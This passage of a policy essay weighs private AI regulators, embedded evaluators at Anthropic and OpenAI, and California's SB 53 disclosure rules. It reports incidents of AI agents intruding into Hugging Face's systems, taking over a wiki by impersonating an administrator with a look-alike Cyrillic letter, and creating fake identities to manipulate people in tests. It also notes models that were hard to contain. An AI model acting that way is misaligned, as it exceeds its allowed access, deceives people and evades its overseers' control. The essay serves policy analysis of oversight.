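Ball relies mainly on license revocation to keep developers away from lax regulators. Revoking a regulator's license would end liability protection for all its clients at once. He calls this penalty a "blunt instrument" and expects the government to use it only after serious misconduct.

But revoking a regulator's license gets harder as the regulator certifies more developers. Only a handful of firms build frontier models, so if four of them shared a regulator, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The developers would know that an administration that saw them as national assets in a race with China would have a strong reason to leave the license in place.

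A lax regulator could become a safer choice for its clients as it grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it saves each client $10 million a year compared with a stricter regulator, and that losing the liability shield would cost a client $100 million. Each client has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a scandal that exposes the regulator. If the regulator has one client, the government revokes its license after 90 percent of scandals. The client's expected loss is $18 million a year, so it does better with the stricter regulator. With four clients, the chance of at least one scandal rises to 59 percent. But if the government then revokes the license only 10 percent of the time, each client's expected loss falls to $5.9 million, and all four do better by staying.

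Accounting firms have faced this kind of threat. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice. The firm gave up auditing public companies, which left four large firms. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but too late to save Andersen. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping clients evade taxes. A conviction might have left only three large firms. Prosecutors charged KPMG but agreed to drop the case in return for $456 million and internal reforms.

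Ball's threat would be more credible if each private regulator had one or two clients. But as Hadfield and Clark warned, a regulator needs several clients before it can risk losing one. Five or six developers can't supply enough business to satisfy both conditions. A government could more easily use smaller penalties, such as removing protection only from models that the regulator approved after it began ignoring violations.

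### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors check factories' pollution, had a collective penalty much like Ball's. If the state found an auditor's reports inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void its reports on other factories, but many auditors still filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed recertification every two years and couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

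But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a payment spent about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Those lowest prices didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them, so auditors had little reason to fear its severe penalties.

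The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
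- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

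Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. More truthful AI audits might not make developers more careful unless someone with similar power to penalize them acted on the results.

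Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The first two changes resemble Anthropic's proposals for random assignment and a common industry fund. The trial is good evidence for trying both, but random assignment suits a compulsory scheme better than Ball's, where a developer assigned a strict regulator could leave and go back to ordinary negligence law.

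Surprise checks would work in either kind of scheme. A licensing commission could hire a second team to repeat a fifth of a private regulator's tests, and California could require something similar when it writes SB 813's rules on assessors' independence. The second team could give the same model the same thousand requests for help with a dangerous virus and compare the answers. It would have more trouble checking a judgment that the model won't deceive its developer next year, and it wouldn't notice a danger neither team had thought to test for.

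In Gujarat, the government set the pollution limits, so an auditor could be lenient only by lying. Under Ball's plan, the private regulator writes the safety standard itself. It could attract clients by publishing a weak standard and then truthfully report that they all met it. Repeating its tests wouldn't reveal misconduct. The licensing commission would have to judge whether the standard was strict enough, which requires much of the expertise that Ball thinks government lacks.

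### Credit ratings and Wi-Fi

In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht compares private AI regulators with credit rating agencies. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the companies that issue the debt usually pay for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave good ratings to very risky loans.

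Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the rating agencies' incentives. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of bundled debt. Its internal monitoring team made more accurate judgments than the team that dealt with customers, but customers received the less accurate ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

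Neither study was a randomized trial, but both fit the pattern in Gujarat. The political record is also discouraging. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives. The three largest rating agencies kept their official recognition after 2008, which gives little reason to expect that a government would readily carry out Ball's threat.

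Private oversight has a better record in technical standards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards bodies have governed digital technology well and could do the same for AI. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect computers to local networks, but a rival standard, Wi-Fi, won because it had better range and speed. Competition between standards bodies helped too. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, grew tired of the slow debates at one standards body and set up another, the World Wide Web Consortium, which standardized the web.

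Mueller and Yoo write that companies gain from adopting standards that make products work together, but that other AI standards impose costs without an immediate benefit, and that companies might favor whichever body requires the least of them. A laptop that doesn't follow the Wi-Fi standard won't connect to the network, so its buyer notices right away, but a developer with a weak standard for preventing biological misuse might sell its model for years before anyone noticed. Private bodies may therefore do well at tasks such as agreeing on a common format for incident reports, but credit ratings are a closer precedent than Wi-Fi for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

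Mueller and Yoo think a race to the bottom is unlikely, partly because companies fear that government will step in if private standards look inadequate. They cite a 2000 study of corporate environmental policy by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett as evidence that this threat works. But government has to keep enough expertise to notice when private oversight is failing, and Leicht doubts that it would.

### Leicht's three objections

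Leicht broadly favors governing AI through markets, and he thinks lawsuits and private audits would restrain the makers of ordinary technology. He doubts they would restrain developers who think they are about to change the world. Such a developer might expect that change to make it too rich and powerful for a lawsuit to matter. It would then have no reason to seek protection from lawsuits, and could opt out of private oversight just before releasing its most dangerous model.

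In the worked example of when a developer would join, certification cost $10 million a year and the shield was worth $32 million. If the developer's leaders believe there is a 75 percent chance that AI will soon make any court judgment irrelevant, the shield is worth only $8 million to them, so they stay out.

Leicht concedes that these are unusual cases, but thinks many of the ways AI could go badly wrong are concentrated in them. He wants government to be able to intervene before a release, which Ball's private regulators couldn't do. To know when to intervene, officials would have to study the same models as the private regulators. Leicht calls this duplication inefficient but acceptable. He worries more that politicians would stop paying for public expertise once private bodies were doing the daily work.

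The objection applies to fines as well as lawsuits, so it is a stronger argument for a power to block models, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, than for ordinary regulation. It also holds only if executives can act on their expectations alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in 2026, and their new shareholders may take lawsuits more seriously than executives do.

His second objection concerns secrecy. As governments come to treat advanced AI as a strategic asset, a developer could argue that its information is too sensitive to show a private regulator. That argument would be harder to make against a government agency. If the government agreed and exempted some developers, the rest would face a burden that their exempt rivals did not. The government could also require private regulators to meet strict security standards. Leicht prefers this option, but he points out that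 expensive security would keep new regulators out of the market and let the government decide which ones exist, whereas Ball's plan depends on competition among regulators.

Private evaluators attract attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a government would probably want stronger assurance before letting private staff examine a model with military uses.

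Leicht's third objection is that the plan depends on bad liability law staying in place. Ball compares existing liability to a casino and says he rejects it. Leicht replies that the plan preserves this system to give developers a reason to accept private regulation, and that developers of any new technology without a private regulator would still be subject to it. He is more hopeful than Ball that legislators would improve the law without the plan.

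Ball's own history of tort law gives some support to that hope. By the 1980s, he writes, makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment were struggling to find or afford insurance because lawsuits had become unpredictable. Many states then capped some damages and raised their standards for scientific evidence, and the law became more predictable. But those reforms continued into the 2000s, and frontier developers may not be able to wait decades.

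### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The shield in Ball's paper covers only customers' misuse, so the victims of a model that escapes from its developer's tests could still sue. But the shield therefore gives a developer no direct reason to let a private regulator examine unreleased models.

A private regulator could still demand safeguards for a developer's internal research models, because Ball wants it to oversee the whole company. It could refuse to certify the developer's public chatbot until those models were secured. This would work only while the developer needed protection for the chatbot. A company that kept its best models for its own use would need that protection less, because its customers would have less to misuse.

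Several incidents in 2026 fell outside the shield. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major ones by early September. One was the OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. In another, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. They posed as one of its administrators by replacing the "e" in the username with a similar-looking Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without disclosing it.

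No customer had misused a model in either case, so a certificate under Ball's plan would not have affected a claim against OpenAI by Hugging Face or the wiki's owner. In the third incident, agents created fake human identities during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute and used them to try to manipulate people. This incident is harder to classify because someone other than the developer was running the agents. But a safety test is hardly misuse, so a court would probably have ruled that the shield did not cover it either.

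Checking a model just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit financially because it sells this kind of work, but its point about timing applies to any yearly audit.

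### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Neither company received a safe harbor in return, so developers will evidently accept some private oversight without one. The two companies may have wanted to reassure the public, or to show Congress that stricter laws were unnecessary, as Mueller and Yoo would expect.

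Anthropic brought in six METR employees in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

That is a real change from METR's earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, under terms that let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic didn't block it or redact anything. Anthropic did make redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November under terms that allowed METR to disclose them. METR stated its main conclusions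 freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. The surprise visits in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollution. A second evaluator could check METR's work in the same way only if Anthropic let it see the evidence that the public can't see.

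METR raises its own money, and reported in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for risk assessments. Anthropic pays its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. This arrangement is close to the old system in Gujarat, in which the client chose and paid the auditor. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

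### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Each has a specific task, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
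- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

The assessors' access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved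 engineer therefore couldn't discuss a skipped test with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI show how much these arrangements can differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
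|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who pays | METR raises its own funds; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, for non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
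| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | What OpenAI refused, and how its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Who may end it | Anthropic, according to a critic, Gyges | The pilot ends after six weeks; both sides intend a larger one in 2027 |

Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn from its report whether those models are safe. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, however, will receive the full findings. Ball's shield would give a developer no direct reason to accept oversight of such models.

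Apollo has a useful protection against censorship, because OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding just for being unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

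### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator can depend financially on a developer without charging it a fee. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. These donations came without conditions, and Transluce refuses money that would give a donor control over its work. Still, more than a third of its income came from people whose wealth may depend on the success of AI companies.

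Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators, AI companies and charities concerned with AI risk are closely connected. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman also notes that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a government regulator with legal powers over the plant, whereas METR and Transluce have no authority over the companies that host them.

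Gyges made a harsher case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before METR's team started work. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared an office building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

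Social ties don't prove that METR is lenient, and few people outside this small field know how to test a frontier model. But even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment of OpenAI in 2027 and hasn't yet settled the terms, so it will write its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the next assessment.

Anthropic could make its commitment harder to abandon quietly by writing METR's access into its SB 53 framework. California could then seek a penalty if Anthropic denied METR access without changing the framework. Anthropic could still end the arrangement by changing the framework, but it would have to justify the change publicly.

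## Whether disclosure and whistleblowing reveal what matters

Few evaluators work inside AI companies, and the companies control what those evaluators see. Under a transparency-only rule, everyone else depends on what developers publish and what employees are willing to reveal. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so its supporters can cite nearly a year of results. Most of these results concern whether outsiders learn more, and there is much less evidence on whether disclosure makes anyone safer.

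### What developers have published

Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that SB 53's heavier duties apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Several already had safety policies, but Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025.

Some of the most detailed disclosures go beyond what California requires. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and lists weaknesses in its own argument, such as the chance that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of these reports but had changed his mind. He thought Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it "rather alarming", though he was assuming that the company hadn't left out the worst.

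The report is 186 pages long, and few people will read all of it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gave SB 53 only partial marks for transparency because the law produces plenty of disclosure but doesn't check that anyone understands it. That analysis graded only the statute, and nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the frameworks companies wrote to comply with it, although allowing such comparisons was one of the main reasons to require the frameworks.

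The public also doesn't know how many safety incidents developers have reported to the state, and the first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

Even a complete count could miss important events. Under SB 53, a developer has to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model can be reportable without an injury, but only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report its model's intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, which injured nobody. In August, a month after the intrusion, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025, according to Fortune.

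### The complaint about OpenAI's coding model

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that SB 53 now obliges OpenAI to follow. But the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the technical document released with the model, stated that OpenAI was treating the model as "high" without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

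The framework calls for special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Its tests and the judgment of its internal experts suggested that this model couldn't. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin,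 general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, his office did not appear to have announced any penalty against any developer under SB 53, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex remained unresolved.

The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI is good evidence that disclosure can inform outsiders. The group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what the company said about the release, and under SB 53, breaking those promises could be illegal. But outsiders couldn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI's defense relied partly on judgments made inside the company.

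The dispute gives other developers another reason to write vague promises, because a company can later choose whichever plausible reading suits it. The attorney general could discourage this by publishing short decisions on complaints, including those he rejects, so that developers learn how he reads unclear promises and critics find out when they were wrong.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

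*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best independent measure of what AI companies disclose. It scores 13 companies by how many of 100 indicators each one satisfies. Each indicator is a piece of information that a company could disclose about how it built its main model, what the model can do or how people use it. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

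The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and the business software company Writer came second with 72, according to AIgazine, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The large frontier companies finished in the middle.

Part of the decline comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Removing xAI and Midjourney would raise the 2025 average to about 45, still well below 58, but the averages alone don't show how much less the same companies were disclosing.

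The index came out in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it doesn't measure the law's effects. It could serve as a baseline if the next edition keeps enough of the same indicators.

It also measures much that SB 53 does not cover, such as where training data comes from and how much a model affects the environment. IBM earned its score partly by giving researchers enough detail to reproduce its training data. Such detail is useful, but IBM's model is far from the frontier, and a developer could publish its whole training set without explaining how it would stop a model from helping someone make a virus.

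The lowest scores are more relevant to the case for a mandate. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported that xAI disclosed nothing about its model's risks or how it reduced them, and concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it. SB 53 removes some of that choice for companies large enough to qualify, so it may add most to public knowledge about companies that used to disclose little.

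### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer published with what it knew. METR's work at Anthropic allowed such a comparison on how much AI was speeding up AI development. Faster research would leave everyone less time to prepare for dangerous models, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported much the same thing. The private version of the risk report, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that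 "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. A year of research would cover almost 24 months of progress at the old pace if the factor were 1.97, but about 14 months if it were 1.2.

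In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published this review on 5 November together with a broader assessment of Anthropic's progress. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

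| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Summaries such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out most of this uncertainty. The Scripps News article described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

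Anthropic's private report from August is better evidence than METR's October estimate that the company's public statement in August understated the acceleration. METR's estimate doesn't prove the statement false, because the two used different baselines. The statement compared Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the speed of progress with an earlier period, whatever had caused the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, so if progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic also had newer models by October.

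Anthropic's statement was literally true on its central estimate, since 1.97 is less than two. SB 53 prohibits both false and materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its good-faith exception covers both kinds. A company can comply with the law and still give readers a mistaken impression they cannot correct.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that including Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting acceleration much clearer. California's officials, who receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of models, may have known more than the public did.

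METR corrected the public account, but it published its review 16 weeks after Anthropic had assessed its models. If research was moving at twice the old speed, those 16 weeks were equivalent to about seven months of progress at the old speed. Anthropic's redactions also left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

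Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals is serious, because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk the report was meant to describe. But it doesn't require hiding the evidence from everyone. Developers that redact their SB 53 documents must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The state could treat an evaluator's report the same way and read the unredacted version. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

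The case is weaker evidence that Anthropic was hiding a danger. METR agreed that the risk was low, and it found the discrepancy because Anthropic had voluntarily shown it the private figures. METR (2026) had similarly accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report that risk was very low, but found the evidence for it inadequate. No other developer had allowed a comparable check of its published claims about research speed. A company that publishes nothing about its research speed can't be caught understating it, so critics who treat Anthropic's disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing may persuade its rivals to disclose less.

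On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold. The filing gave investors information that the August report had not, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR's findings prompted it. Declaring that a threshold has been met also doesn't make a model safer unless the company then changes what it does.

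### What employees have revealed

SB 53 also relies on employees to report what developers don't publish, and the public knows even less about how well that works. Large developers don't have to disclose how many people use their anonymous internal channels or what happens to the reports. The attorney general's first anonymized summary of employee reports is due in 2027. No employee appears to have brought a public case under the law's protections. This could mean that companies treat critics well, that critics don't trust the channels, or that disputes end in private settlements.

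A survey could help distinguish between these explanations, but nobody appears to have published a representative survey of AI lab staff. Hospitals regularly ask their workers whether they feel able to report mistakes. California could pay an outside group to ask AI developers' staff the same question anonymously every year. The survey would be most useful if it included people who had noticed a problem and kept quiet.

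The most prominent recent account from inside the companies came through the press. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

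OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

These employees told the public something no SB 53 document had made clear. But "many" could mean dozens or hundreds of people, and those willing to talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. The article also contained little that an outside expert could test. Because SB 53 doesn't clearly protect warnings to journalists, these employees took a greater legal risk than they would have by writing to the attorney general.

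Employees can also be mistaken about what they see. Brinsa reported that Anthropic staff, in informal Slack polls, estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Setting up an experiment in an hour instead of a day doesn't speed up research much if the results still take a week. An engineer who told Congress that AI research was moving 12 times faster would be honest but probably wrong. Officials need someone who can check a warning against data, as METR did.

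Corporate fraud offers better evidence on how often employees expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identified who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

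Of the employees who spoke up and whom the researchers could identify by name, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, they had quit under pressure or their duties had changed significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to speak up. People who expose fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards weren't available. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. SB 53 and Senator Grassley's bill offer no such reward.

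These percentages cover only the frauds that someone discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on the number of old frauds that came to light at Arthur Andersen's clients after the firm collapsed in 2002, when they had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny.

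That detection rate comes from an economy with compulsory audits, a powerful regulator, investigative reporters and investors who profit from finding bad news. Frontier AI has less of each. An AI engineer may also find it harder to recognize wrongdoing than an accountant who sees a false invoice, since experts disagree about which tests a careful developer would run. Employees will probably expose some serious problems at AI companies, but legislators shouldn't assume that a lack of reports means there are none.

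### Whether anyone is safer

SB 53's first year provides almost no evidence about whether the law improves safety. Outsiders learned more from the Midas Project's complaint and METR's review, but neither shows that a developer ran a better test or delayed a dangerous model because it had to publish something. Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to judge the law by counting them.

Mining is a better test because injuries are common. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already available on a government website, so the law mainly brought them to investors' attention. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines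 whose owners weren't registered. At the mines covered by the rule, citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the others. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.

This is encouraging for supporters of disclosure. Owners made their mines safer even though the rule set no new safety standard and revealed nothing secret. The small loss of productivity suggests they did so by changing how people worked.

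But the mine owners had to report what government inspectors had found. Every inspector applied the same federal rules, and an owner couldn't improve its record by writing weaker ones. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own tests and describes the results in its own words. Investors can easily compare the number of citations at two mines, but they can't easily compare two developers' frameworks. So the study gives more support to publishing an independent assessor's findings than to publishing a company's account of itself.

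Employee reports may also change what companies do. Wilde (2017) found that after employees filed retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, their companies became less likely to misstate their accounts than similar companies, and that the improvement lasted at least two years. Accounting rules define a correct statement, but a developer warned about an untested model may want to do better and still not know which test would find the danger.

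California could learn more from its law by requiring developers to publish a few comparable facts about each model, such as how long outside evaluators had with it before release, which dangerous capabilities they tested, how many serious problems they found, and how many of those the developer fixed before release. A developer could still choose evaluators who find little. But if testing time increased after developers had to publish it, or if developers fixed more of the problems before release, legislators would have their first direct evidence that disclosure was changing how companies handle their models.
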